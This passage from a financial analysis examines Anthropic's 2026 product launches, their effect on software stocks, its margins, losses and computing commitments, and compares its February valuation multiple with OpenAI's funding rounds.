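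Every plugin component is an ordinary file that Anthropic published for free. Customers can rewrite the files to suit their work, but rivals can also copy them. The plugins were therefore worth little to Anthropic on their own, and could earn money only by leading people to pay for Claude or use it more.

### The fall in software shares

Shares in companies that sell software and information to professionals fell heavily on Tuesday 3 February. Some investors blamed the plugins that Anthropic had launched the previous Friday, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (Oguh, Indyk and Masoni, 2026). Most of the figures below for share price falls come from The Star's copy of that report, and the one for Thomson Reuters comes from eWEEK.

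| Company | Main business | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | 19.7% |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal research and software | nearly 18% |
| RELX | Legal and scientific information | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal and tax information | about 13% |
| FactSet | Financial data | 10.5% |
| Morningstar | Investment research | 9% |

In London, shares in the credit-data company Experian, the accounting-software maker Sage, the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) and the education publisher Pearson fell by between 6% and 12%. RELX was on course for its worst day since 1988. *AI software sell-off* (Evans, 2026) reported that selling of RELX and LSEG continued the next day.

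Investors had expected these companies to be among the main winners from AI, because they could add it to products that professionals already bought. Now Anthropic, which made the AI itself, was offering tools for the same jobs. A legal department that already paid for Claude might decide it no longer needed separate software to review contracts. In a note on Thomson Reuters quoted by The Edge Singapore, Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that Anthropic's move into law was "heightening competition".

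Other analysts thought the market had overreacted or misjudged the threat. Traders and analysts told Reuters that fear often outweighed the companies' business prospects. In *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*, Morningstar considered Thomson Reuters' software for automating legal work more exposed than its legal database. A set of instructions for reviewing contracts doesn't include a century of court decisions, so a lawyer looking for a precedent still needs a database. But Thomson Reuters was counting on the software for much of its growth, and expected to spend over $200 million on generative AI in each of 2025 and 2026.

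The plugins also can't have caused the whole decline, because much of it happened before Anthropic released them. A large fund of American software shares lost 15% in January, its worst month since 2008. Its 4.6% fall on 3 February was its sixth daily loss in a row, and three of those losses came before the day of the plugins' release. RELX had also already fallen a long way from its peak of the previous February. Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the fund manager Schroders, told Reuters that Anthropic's legal tool had accelerated "a deepening structural debate" about such companies. His account fits this timing better than the idea that the tool caused the fall.

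Capital Brief's *Anthropic launches AI tools for investment banking, HR and design* later reported that Anthropic's releases had wiped more than $800 billion off software shares worldwide. That figure overstates Anthropic's effect if it includes losses from before 30 January. The sell-off is good evidence that investors feared AI agents, but it reveals little about how many people were paying for Cowork, which had been open to business customers for only eleven days.

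### Opus 4.6 and the GDPval-AA test

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two days after the sell-off. It was the first Opus model that could take in up to a million tokens at once, though this feature was still in testing. It could also summarise its earlier work when a task grew too long, and automatically use more reasoning when a problem needed it. In Claude Code, several copies of the model could work on separate parts of a job at the same time. Anthropic also improved its Excel add-in and introduced one for PowerPoint.

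The larger capacity is useful to a lawyer or banker with hundreds of pages to search if the model can find the relevant passages. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a test with eight pieces of information hidden in a very long text, while the cheaper Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%. Earlier Opus models couldn't process a text that long.

Opus 4.6 had the same basic price per token as Opus 4.5. For requests of more than 200,000 tokens, Anthropic charged twice as much for input tokens and 50% more for output tokens, so a 500,000-token set of documents cost $5.00 as input instead of $2.50.

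Anthropic told investors that Opus 4.6 led the world on GDPval-AA, a test of office work run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The test's 220 tasks come from a collection that OpenAI published in September 2025 and cover 44 occupations in nine economic sectors. They include preparing presentations, analysing data and editing video. Each model can run commands on a computer and browse the web, and it has to produce finished files.

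Artificial Analysis compares models' results in pairs and turns the wins and losses into Elo ratings, a system that chess players also use. Only the gap between two ratings matters. If one model is *d* points ahead of another, its expected share of wins is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Opus 4.6 scored 1606, about 144 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, its closest rival from another company. Under the formula, that lead gives an expected win rate of 70%, which matches the figure in Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026). Its 190-point lead over Opus 4.5 implies an expected win rate of about 75%.

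That was a clear lead. Artificial Analysis had worked with Anthropic to test the model before its release, but OpenAI had chosen the tasks, so the tasks are unlikely to have favoured Claude. But the rating doesn't show how often the work was good enough to use, because a model can win with a poor report if the other model's is worse. The tasks are also self-contained, whereas an employee often has to work out what a manager wants or ask a colleague for a missing file.

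Opus 4.6 used about 160 million tokens to achieve its better results on GDPval-AA, or roughly 730,000 per task, which was 30% to 60% more than Opus 4.5. It was the most expensive model Artificial Analysis had yet run on the test. The higher token use could bring Anthropic more revenue from customers who pay by the token.

Opus 4.6 kept first place for only twelve days. On 17 February, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored 1633, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026). With a 27-point lead, Sonnet would win about 54% of comparisons, so the two models were nearly equal. Sonnet's tokens cost 40% less, but it used 280 million of them. If both models had the same ratio of input to output tokens, the test cost slightly more to run on Sonnet.

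Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and, in September, 5.5, although Dubach (2026) notes that customers can still use Opus 4.6 until at least February 2027. Long-term investors were therefore betting that Anthropic would keep producing leading models, since each would soon be out of date.

### The enterprise launch of 24 February

Twelve days after announcing the round, Anthropic held an online event for business customers and presented ten more plugins. Constellation Research's *Anthropic expands Cowork plugins across enterprise functions* lists them, and half were for finance:

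| Field | Plugins |
|---|---|
| Finance | Financial analysis, investment banking, equity research, private equity, wealth management |
| Running a company | Human resources, engineering, operations |
| Design and marketing | Design, brand voice |

Anthropic's *Install financial services plugins for Cowork* describes a core plugin for financial analysis and others that add to it. The core plugin can value a company by comparing it with similar ones, or by estimating its future cash flows and calculating what they are worth today. A banker might have Claude build such a comparison in Excel and then turn the results into PowerPoint slides. Anthropic released a test version of this link between Excel and PowerPoint at the same event.

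The finance plugins can use connectors to FactSet, LSEG, S&P Global and the index provider MSCI to get the reliable data a banker needs to compare companies. Other new connectors link to Google's email, calendar and file storage, LegalZoom, the electronic-signature service Docusign and the legal AI company Harvey. Plugin contributors included LSEG, S&P Global and Slack, Salesforce's messaging service.

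Companies also gained more control over Cowork. *Anthropic boosts Claude Cowork with new plugins, admin tools* (Tarre, 2026) explains that they could set up private collections of plugins and decide which employees had access to each. For example, a bank could write a plugin with its own rules for checking a loan and give it only to its lending team. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Claude Beyond Chat Into Enterprise Workflows* adds that administrators could track usage and costs, which large companies typically require before they buy. These controls probably mattered more for sales than the plugins did, because a company's own staff could write a plugin but couldn't add controls to Claude.

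This time, shares in the companies involved rose, with Thomson Reuters gaining 11% and RELX 5.5%, according to the Law Society Gazette. Thomson Reuters' chief executive, Steve Hasker, had appeared at the event as a customer, and RELX's legal business, LexisNexis, announced the same day that it was building Anthropic's legal plugin into its own AI product. If prices had stayed level since the sell-off, the gains would have recovered only about half of what Thomson Reuters lost on 3 February and about a third of what RELX lost.

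### Software companies as customers and rivals

Many of the companies that Cowork threatened were also buying Claude. Thomson Reuters had used Anthropic's tools to rebuild CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers that competes with the legal plugin. At the event, Hasker called Claude a key model for Thomson Reuters but stressed that the company used several. "If Anthropic is the lead model that's fantastic," he said. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, also took part as a customer, and Constellation Research saw it as a possible future rival.

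If a law firm uses CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters pays Anthropic for the tokens that Claude processes, and if the firm uses Cowork, it pays Anthropic directly. But a software company that already uses several models can easily send more of its work to another one, as Spellbook did. Smaller companies have more to fear from Cowork, because a start-up with a single product can't fall back on a large database as Thomson Reuters can. When Cowork came out, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) warned in its headline that it could threaten dozens of start-ups.

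Anthropic also depends on the larger software companies for access to data. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation, called the links to email and office files "a good first step" but thought Anthropic most needed transactional data, such as records of orders and payments. Other companies' software often holds those records. In September, for example, Anthropic released a plugin that brings a salesperson's accounts and deals from Salesforce into Claude, with 37 ready-made sales skills. During testing, only organisations that Salesforce approves can use it.

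Hasker thought law firms, accountants and corporate legal departments would need about 18 months, until August 2027, to reorganise their work well enough to benefit from the new tools. Thomson Reuters gains if customers don't rush to replace its software, so he may have been too cautious, but his estimate is a reasonable warning against expecting large sales of Cowork within weeks of its launch.

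### The missing sales figure for Cowork

Anthropic's funding announcement gave a revenue run rate of $2.5 billion for Claude Code but no figure for Cowork. The company's later launch posts and release notes don't give one either, so there is no direct evidence that Cowork had brought in significant revenue by February, or of how much it has brought in since.

One reason may be that Anthropic doesn't sell Cowork separately. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* lists it as part of the Team and Enterprise plans. Cowork adds revenue only when it leads someone to subscribe, keep a subscription they would have cancelled, move to a more expensive plan or pay for extra use.

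At first, Cowork could have led people to buy the more expensive plans, because only Max subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month could use it. But Anthropic opened it to the $20 Pro plan after four days. For Cowork to add $1 billion to the run rate, about a million people would have had to move from Pro to the $100 plan, or about 4.2 million new subscribers would have had to join at $20. That might have happened over a year, but was unlikely in the month before the funding announcement.

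In April, Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* reported that the vast majority of Cowork use within companies came from teams other than engineering. This is some evidence that demand for agents had spread beyond coding, but it doesn't show how many people used Cowork.

According to the same post, employees in operations, marketing, finance and legal departments mostly used Claude for tasks around their core work, such as project updates, slides and background research, rather than for the core work itself. The venture capital firm Airtree, for instance, had Claude prepare for board meetings by collecting a company's files, messages and news about its competitors. Using Claude this way saves time, but it is far from replacing the specialist software whose makers' shares had fallen in February. It may also be worth less to customers than finished code.

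Subscription revenue is weak, indirect evidence of Cowork's effect on revenue. It was about $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026 and about $3.7 billion in the third quarter alone, growing slightly faster than total revenue. Cowork could have contributed to the increase, since Anthropic made it generally available in April and extended it to phones and the web in July. But subscriptions also cover chat and Claude Code, and new models came out over the same months.

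On 16 September, Anthropic began merging Cowork into the main Claude product, starting with Pro and Max subscribers. Every conversation now begins as a chat, and Claude uses Cowork's abilities when a task needs them. Someone might ask a question about a contract and then have Claude rewrite it, without choosing Cowork. The merger could greatly increase the number of people who use an agent, but it would also leave Anthropic with no obvious way to tell which subscriptions Cowork had brought in.

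### Whether the launches explain the price

The round had already closed before the 24 February launch, so the launch played no part in the valuation unless investors knew about it in advance. It could have influenced the next round, in May.

The earlier launches came while Anthropic was still raising money, but the valuation stayed at the $350 billion Bloomberg Law had reported five days before Cowork came out. Investors may have agreed on that figure as early as December, since Fintech News Switzerland, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the term sheet already included it.

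Investors could have seen Cowork before the public did, since GIC and Coatue already owned shares and companies often show major investors what they plan to release. But Cowork had no customers at that point, so they couldn't have known how people would respond to it, let alone that the plugins would alarm the stock market.

The launches may have had more effect on the amount raised. Because the price was fixed, good news made the shares look cheaper and gave investors who had hesitated in early January more reason to buy in February. But the target had reportedly doubled by late January, before the plugins and Opus 4.6 came out. Anthropic's revenue was also rising fast, partly because of Claude Code, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase, if any, came from Cowork.

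In public comments, the lead investors also cited more established strengths. Philippe Laffont of Coatue credited Anthropic's focus on "agentic coding and enterprise-grade AI systems". Chris Emanuel, head of technology investment at GIC, cited its leadership and technical depth. They probably saw Cowork as a sign that Anthropic could turn its success in coding into products for other professions. At $380 billion, they were paying partly for that possibility, although no sales figures for Cowork had been published.

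## What the revenue costs to earn

Every sale of Claude uses computing power that Anthropic has to pay for. The company had an operating loss of about $8 billion in 2025. It made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, then lost money again in the third.

### Three measures of profit

Each use of Claude costs Anthropic money, because chips in a data centre have to run the model for every request, a process called inference. An ordinary software company spends heavily to write a program, but serving one more customer costs it little. Anthropic also has to pay for the large amount of computing needed to train each new model before that model brings in any revenue.

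Inference costs rise with use, but the cost of training a model is fixed, so training should take up a smaller share of revenue as sales grow. However, most of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent models, so the company has to keep paying to train new ones.

The usual measures of profit include different parts of these costs:

| Measure | What it subtracts from revenue | Anthropic in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
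| Gross margin (as a share of revenue) | The direct cost of serving customers, mostly inference | about 40%, by its own forecast |
| Operating result | That cost plus training, salaries, marketing and other running costs | loss of about $8.1 billion |
| Net result | All of the above plus interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments | loss of about $42 billion |

### What the public knew in February

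Before the funding announcement, outsiders learned about Anthropic's costs mainly from leaks to The Information, a technology news site. Deep News' *Revenue Soars as Anthropic Lowers Gross Margin Forecast* (2026), published on 22 January, relayed some of that site's reporting. Anthropic had earlier hoped for a 50% gross margin in 2025, but inference cost 23% more than planned, and by December it expected 40%. That was still far better than in 2024, when the margin was −94% and Anthropic spent $194 to serve every $100 of sales. Anthropic had also forecast a margin above 70% by 2027, close to what listed software companies typically earn.

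At a 40% gross margin, Anthropic had $40 left from each $100 of revenue in 2025 after the cost of serving customers. It put its training costs at about $4.1 billion, or $89 per $100 of revenue, which left it $49 short before most of its other expenses.

OpenAI's gross margin was lower, at 33% for 2025, according to The Information. That figure includes the cost of serving free users, but including that cost would have lowered Anthropic's margin only to about 38%. Such comparisons are rough because companies classify costs differently. The Information noted that some AI start-ups count part of their inference costs as marketing, which raises their gross margin without reducing their losses. It also reported that Cursor, one of Anthropic's big customers, had a gross margin of −23% in the quarter ending in January. Cursor's investors were therefore probably paying part of its bill for Claude.

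On 27 January, The Information reported that Anthropic now expected revenue of up to $18 billion in 2026 and $55 billion in 2027. But costs were growing faster than revenue, and Anthropic now expected to stop using up cash in 2028, a year later than it had previously forecast. Reuters repeated the revenue forecast in *Anthropic hikes 2026 revenue forecast 20%, The Information reports* (Dey, 2026) but could not immediately verify it. If the leak was accurate, the February investors agreed to their price while Anthropic was forecasting about two more years of cash losses.

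Anthropic's 2025 operating loss was much larger than the leaked figures suggested. Deep News gives a loss of about $5.2 billion on Anthropic's most optimistic projection, measured as EBITDA, which excludes interest, tax and the falling value of equipment. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, reported operating expenses of $12.65 billion from a draft of the prospectus, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure. Subtracting the year's revenue of $4.585 billion gives an operating loss of $8.07 billion.

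The leaked gross margin fits these accounts better. A 40% margin implies that serving customers cost about $2.75 billion. Adding $4.1 billion for training gives $6.85 billion, within 7% of the computing expense in the draft.

### Profit in the second quarter, loss in the third

In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned only 69 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. The ratio tripled by the second quarter of 2026 and then fell:

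| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | $3.4 billion | 1.40 | −$1.67 billion |
| Second | $11.56 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 | +$0.97 billion |
| Third | $16.96 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.72 | −$0.57 billion |

Sacra gives the ratios for the second and third quarters, and Rijo gives the operating results for those quarters and for the first half. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

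Revenue of 1.72 times computing expense means that computing took 58% of revenue. The remaining 42% is not the gross margin, because the computing expense includes training and research, which gross margin leaves out, and excludes the other costs of serving customers. If training still took a large part of the computing, the gross margin was probably well above 42%.

In the second quarter, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and computing costs rose by $2.2 billion, equal to 32 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. In the third quarter, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and computing costs by $4.3 billion, or 80 cents of each extra dollar. Anthropic mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than similar computing under its long contracts. It did not say how much more. If the premium was 50%, buying the same computing under long contracts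 would have cost $3.3 billion and given Anthropic an operating profit of about $1.1 billion.

Anthropic also blamed a noncash charge of $2.0 billion, which came from matching its employees' donations to charity. Excluding only that charge, the quarter would have shown an operating profit of $1.4 billion. Anthropic publishes an adjusted operating margin that excludes such donations and the cost of paying staff in shares. Nolan reported that this margin rose from −13% in the first quarter to 19% in the second, then fell to 15% in the third. It is useful for comparing quarters, but it overstates profit because paying staff in shares leaves other shareholders owning less of the company.

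The results were still far better than Anthropic had forecast. In May, PYMNTS's *Anthropic On Track for First Operating Profit as Revenue Surges* reported that the company expected a second-quarter operating profit of $559 million before stock-based pay. The actual profit was $974 million after stock-based pay. The previous summer, Anthropic had told investors not to expect a full-year profit before 2028.

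The prospectus also gives some indirect evidence about the cloud companies' cut. Franzen puts Anthropic's spending on sales, marketing and partnerships at $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic records the cut there, as Patience reported, the cut can't be the share of about 53% implied by the OpenAI memo, which would have come to more than $4 billion.

### The $80.7 billion net loss

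Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, about five times its revenue, but its operating loss was $693 million. About $72.4 billion of the net loss came from changes in the book value of convertible notes and other financing instruments, and Franzen identifies another $8.7 billion of non-cash charges on other instruments.

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends Anthropic $1 billion on a note that converts into 10 million shares, each worth $100 at the time. If the share price rises to $300, the note is worth $3 billion. Anthropic then has to raise the recorded debt from $1 billion to $3 billion and report the $2 billion increase as a loss. But it will repay the investor with the 10 million shares, so it never has to pay that $2 billion in cash.

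Other shareholders do bear a cost, because the investor gets $3 billion of shares for $1 billion. But that cost comes from the terms of the original loan, and their own shares have also tripled in value. The size of the loss therefore mostly reflects how much Anthropic's valuation rose. If the valuation had fallen, the same rule would have produced a paper profit.

Changes in the value of financing instruments also caused most of the third-quarter net loss, accounting for $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Mowshowitz dismisses these losses because the notes had in effect already become shares.

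### The $895 billion of commitments

Anthropic's spending commitments are a more serious concern. The November amendment listed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, which is eleven times the company's October run rate. EconoTimes reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

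These are some of the largest agreements:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom-related equipment leases | $161.2 billion | not given | Only if one side defaults |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | to 2033 | It must pay any shortfall |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | to 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | $110 billion | to 2036 | Terms similar to Google's |
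| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | to 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |

Most of these terms come from Almazora, the later Google total from Rijo, and the SpaceX figures from Fried's *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (2026). The Broadcom, Amazon and Microsoft amounts date from the September draft and may have changed.

Most customers pay by use, so one that spends $10 million a year on Claude could stop next month. Anthropic would still owe Google or Amazon for the computing it had reserved for that customer. Franzen reports that missing some payments could also put Anthropic in default on other agreements. Fried quotes Tomasz Tunguz, an investor at Theory Ventures, who bases the case against Anthropic on these computing contracts and the lack of any guarantee that customers will stay.

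Long contracts lower the cost of each token but leave Anthropic with larger bills if demand falls. The company can't easily avoid this risk, because the main alternative is the short-term computing that hurt its third-quarter margin. Anthropic has also begun buying chips and equipping data centres that other companies operate. Chips and other equipment account for around 80% of a data centre's cost, according to Tully, so Anthropic's capital spending will probably rise sharply from only $482 million in the first half of 2026.

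Much of this risk arose after the February investors had paid. The Google payments in Almazora's list started in April 2026, the Amazon payments in May and the Microsoft payments in November. The announced total also grew from $518 billion in the September draft to $895.4 billion in November, although part of the increase may come from counting more kinds of contract.

### Whether Anthropic can pay

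Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus $14.8 billion it could borrow. It then went public, announcing the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Existing shareholders planned to sell only about 24 million of those shares, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company therefore probably received around $90 billion after fees.

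Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, despite an operating loss of $1.3 billion, partly because pay in shares and the donation charge used no cash. Franzen adds that the timing of customers' payments and suppliers' bills helped in the first half, and that benefit may not last. Still, cash flow turned positive about two years earlier than Anthropic had forecast in January.

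About $213.8 billion of the total commitments comes from agreements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. The SpaceX deal probably makes up much of this, but SpaceX can also cancel it, so Anthropic could lose the computing capacity when it needs it most. EconoTimes reports that agreements without fixed amounts could add $150 billion to $175 billion to the total.

Anthropic's main defence is that it has had too little computing power, rather than too much. It told investors that future demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", and that cloud companies had sometimes refused to sell it as much as it wanted. The $5.0 billion it spent on expensive short-term computing supports this, since a company with idle chips would have little reason to buy it. However, a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence about demand in 2030, when many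 of the payments fall due.

A simple test is to suppose that revenue stays at October's annual pace of $81 billion until the end of 2030. Anthropic's other cash costs were running at roughly $20 billion a year in the third quarter. Over the four and a quarter years from October 2026:

Revenue: $81 billion × 4.25 = $344 billion

Commitments due: $447.5 billion

Other costs: $20 billion × 4.25 = $85 billion

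Shortfall: $188 billion

Anthropic has about $222 billion in cash, including the money from the listing, which is barely enough to cover the gap if revenue doesn't grow. If revenue settled 10% below October's pace, the cash would run out around the end of 2030. Cancelling the SpaceX deal early could save about $100 billion and let Anthropic survive a fall in revenue of nearly 40%. These estimates assume that Anthropic buys no computing beyond its commitments and that its other costs stay level, both of which are unlikely while it is growing. Anthropic could also sell more shares or borrow, but a lasting fall in demand for AI would make either much harder.

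## The price per dollar of revenue, compared with OpenAI's 2025 round

Investors in the February round paid about $27 for each dollar of Anthropic's run-rate revenue. That was a high price for a company still losing money, but OpenAI's investors probably paid more per dollar of revenue the year before. Gilbert (2026) reported that Anthropic's round was the second-largest ever for a private technology company, behind the OpenAI round that SoftBank led in 2025. The two deals are comparable if the revenue figures cover similar periods.

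### How a revenue multiple works

A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by a year's revenue. Investors often use it for companies that have too little profit to judge a price by. The result depends on which revenue they choose:

$380 billion ÷ $14 billion (run rate in February 2026) = 27

$380 billion ÷ $4.585 billion (revenue in 2025) = 83

Both results are correct. Anyone who wants the deal to look three times as expensive can simply use the older figure.

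The multiple also depended on the revenue figure used for Anthropic's next round, in May, which valued the company at $965 billion. The Next Web calculated a multiple of about 22 using four times the revenue Anthropic expected in the second quarter, and 19 using the $50 billion run rate Anthropic expected by the end of July.

The valuation can vary too. Using the pre-money figure of $350 billion lowers February's multiple from 27 to 25.

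### OpenAI's round of March 2025

OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI*, published on 31 March 2025, announced $40 billion of funding at a post-money valuation of $300 billion. Six months earlier, investors had valued the company at $157 billion.

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investment group, agreed to provide the money in two stages and planned to pass $10 billion of the investment on to others. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out the terms:

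| Payment | If OpenAI restructured in time | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| December 2025 | up to $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | up to $40 billion | $20 billion |

OpenAI had until the end of 2025, or early 2026 in some circumstances, to change the rules on who receives its profits and in what order. A nonprofit governed the company, and *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value* (Ghaffary, 2025) reported that OpenAI planned to make its for-profit arm independent. Ghaffary's source described the lower total as an option for SoftBank and said OpenAI could seek other investors to make up the difference.

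The $300 billion valuation therefore included $30 billion that OpenAI had not yet received. Adding only the April payment to the pre-money valuation of $260 billion gives $270 billion. If OpenAI had missed its deadline and found no other investors, the final valuation would have been $280 billion.

SoftBank also had some protection against a fall in OpenAI's value. Its investment would convert into preferred shares with a "1x liquidation preference", so if OpenAI were sold at a low price, SoftBank would get its money back before ordinary shareholders received anything. Private investors often get this protection, which makes them willing to pay more per share. The $300 billion figure is what OpenAI would be worth if every share were worth that price, including those without the protection.

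OpenAI completed its reorganisation in October 2025, according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank made the second payment on 26 December. By then other investors had asked for more shares than planned, which raised their part of the round from $10 billion to $11 billion. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) gives a final total of $41 billion, which is why Gilbert and others write that OpenAI raised "over $40 billion".

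SoftBank supplied $30 billion of that, or 73%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said in Reuters' *OpenAI to raise $40 billion in SoftBank-led round to boost AI efforts* that the list of investors willing to fund plans on that scale "may be largely limited to SoftBank", which might not have enough capital itself. SoftBank planned to borrow most of the money for the April payment. Anthropic named more than thirty investors in its February round, so its price is better evidence of what the wider market would pay.

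### The two prices side by side

*An Eye on OpenAI*, a PitchBook analyst note (Rolfes, 2026), puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13.1 billion. Press reports put its 2024 revenue at about $3.7 billion. Its run rate in March 2025 is harder to find, but Rolfes' figures allow an estimate.

Rolfes divides each company's run rate by the total it has raised from selling shares, and gets 0.26 for OpenAI in 2024. Taking the rounds of 2025 and 2026 out of his total leaves about $23 billion raised by the end of 2024. The run rate was therefore about $6 billion:

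0.26 × $23 billion = $6.0 billion

This fits the reported revenue of $3.7 billion if the annualized pace of sales nearly tripled during 2024. If that pace then grew smoothly and produced $13.1 billion of revenue in 2025, it had reached about $8.5 billion by the end of March.

| Revenue used | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Last full year | $4.585 billion: 83 | about $3.7 billion: 81 |
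| Run rate | $14 billion: 27 | about $8.5 billion: 35 |
| Run rate, net of cloud companies' cut | $12.6–13.2 billion: 29–30 | about $8.5 billion: 35 |
| Year of the round | $33.2 billion in nine months: 11 | $13.1 billion: 23 |

The run-rate row is the fairest way to compare the two prices, because it measures each valuation against the size of the business at the time. Anthropic was cheaper on this measure. The estimate of OpenAI's run rate could easily be off by $1 billion, which would put its multiple anywhere from 32 to 40. But OpenAI's run rate would have had to be about $11 billion, nearly double its level three months earlier, for its multiple to be as low as Anthropic's.

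Counting only the money Anthropic keeps from cloud sales narrows the gap. OpenAI already excludes its partners' share from its revenue, so its figure doesn't change. Using the much larger deduction in OpenAI's memo would raise Anthropic's multiple to 37, slightly above OpenAI's, but that deduction is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's accounts.

Revenue from the last full year is the best basis for someone who trusts only completed accounts. It makes the two prices look almost the same, but it puts the faster-growing company at a disadvantage. By February 2026, Anthropic's sales had already tripled from the previous year's average, while OpenAI's had slightly more than doubled.

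Revenue in the year of the round shows how quickly each company's sales grew relative to its price, though investors could not have known that figure when they paid. Anthropic's multiple had already fallen to 11 after nine months of 2026, and it will fall to about 7 for the full year if the last quarter only matches October's pace.

Investors probably agreed on both prices before the rounds were announced. Anthropic's investors had settled on theirs by early January, when the company's run rate was about $9 billion, so they paid about 42 times revenue. OpenAI's $300 billion valuation was 50 times its run rate at the end of 2024. Anthropic still looks cheaper on these figures, though both multiples look much higher than those based on run rates at the announcements.

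The two deals were also a year apart, and investors may have felt differently about AI by 2026. OpenAI's next round largely avoids this problem. On 27 February 2026, two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. The whole round came to $122 billion, for a post-money valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI's revenue in that quarter was $5.7 billion, or $22.8 billion at an annual pace. Its multiple was therefore 37, nearly twice Anthropic's multiple of 20 on the same basis.

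### Growth, margin and risk

Nobody pays $27 for a dollar of revenue because of that dollar alone. Buyers expect revenue to grow and part of it to become profit, and they want a return that makes up for the chance of losing their money. These expectations can be combined in one formula:

multiple = revenue growth × profit margin × price per dollar of profit ÷ required return

Each part can be a guess about the position in five years. Suppose that investors wanted their money to grow by 25% a year, a high rate suited to a risky company. Suppose also that by 2031 Anthropic keeps 25% of its revenue as profit, and that the stock market pays $25 for each dollar of that profit. Working backwards from $380 billion:

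Value needed in five years: $380 billion × 1.25⁵ = $1,160 billion

Profit needed: $1,160 billion ÷ 25 = $46 billion

Revenue needed: $46 billion ÷ 0.25 = about $186 billion

The required revenue is 13 times Anthropic's February run rate, which means growth of 68% a year for five years. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's valuation in its 2025 round required about $146 billion of revenue, 17 times its estimated run rate.

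The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change | Revenue Anthropic needs in five years |
|---|---|
| None | $186 billion |
| Profit margin of 15% instead of 25% | $309 billion |
| Return of 10% a year instead of 25% | $98 billion |
| Investors' share of the company shrinks by 14% | $216 billion |

The profit margin is the hardest of these to judge. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. If it stayed there, a 25% profit margin would leave only 19 cents of each dollar of revenue for training new models, salaries, marketing and tax. To reach 25%, Anthropic would need a much higher gross margin or would have to spend a far smaller share of its revenue on training.

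The last row of the table shows the effect of dilution. When a company issues new shares, each existing share is a smaller part of the company, so the company has to be worth more for early investors to earn the same return. The 14% is roughly how much the February investors' stake shrank through the May round and the November listing, before counting new shares for staff. Anthropic can use the cash it raised to grow.

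PitchBook worked backwards from the $965 billion valuation in May and found that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Scaled down in proportion to a $380 billion valuation, the required revenue is $136 billion to $177 billion. The assumptions above are therefore slightly stricter than PitchBook's but give a similar result.

Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion in October, so it needs to grow only 2.3-fold to reach $186 billion, or about 21% a year until early 2031. The company has already achieved most of the revenue growth that the February price required, but not the profit.

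### Why OpenAI's revenue cost more

Anthropic was growing faster than OpenAI, so investors would normally have paid more per dollar of its revenue. Anthropic's run rate had risen about tenfold in the year before its round, while OpenAI's had roughly tripled in 2024.

OpenAI's advantage was its audience. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when the 2025 round was announced, so investors were paying $600 per user. Most of those users paid OpenAI nothing, and even a year later, Rolfes counts 55 million paying subscribers among about 905 million weekly users. An investor who expected OpenAI to eventually earn money from nonpaying users, through advertising for example, could reasonably pay more for each dollar of existing revenue.

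OpenAI introduced advertisements in February 2026 and projects $100 billion a year from them by 2030. Rolfes doubts this, since Google took about 17 years to earn that much from advertising and Meta about 15. Until that revenue arrives, free users are an expense, and Rolfes estimates that serving them costs about $2.9 billion, though he doesn't specify the period. Anthropic has fewer free users to support, but also fewer who might become paying customers.

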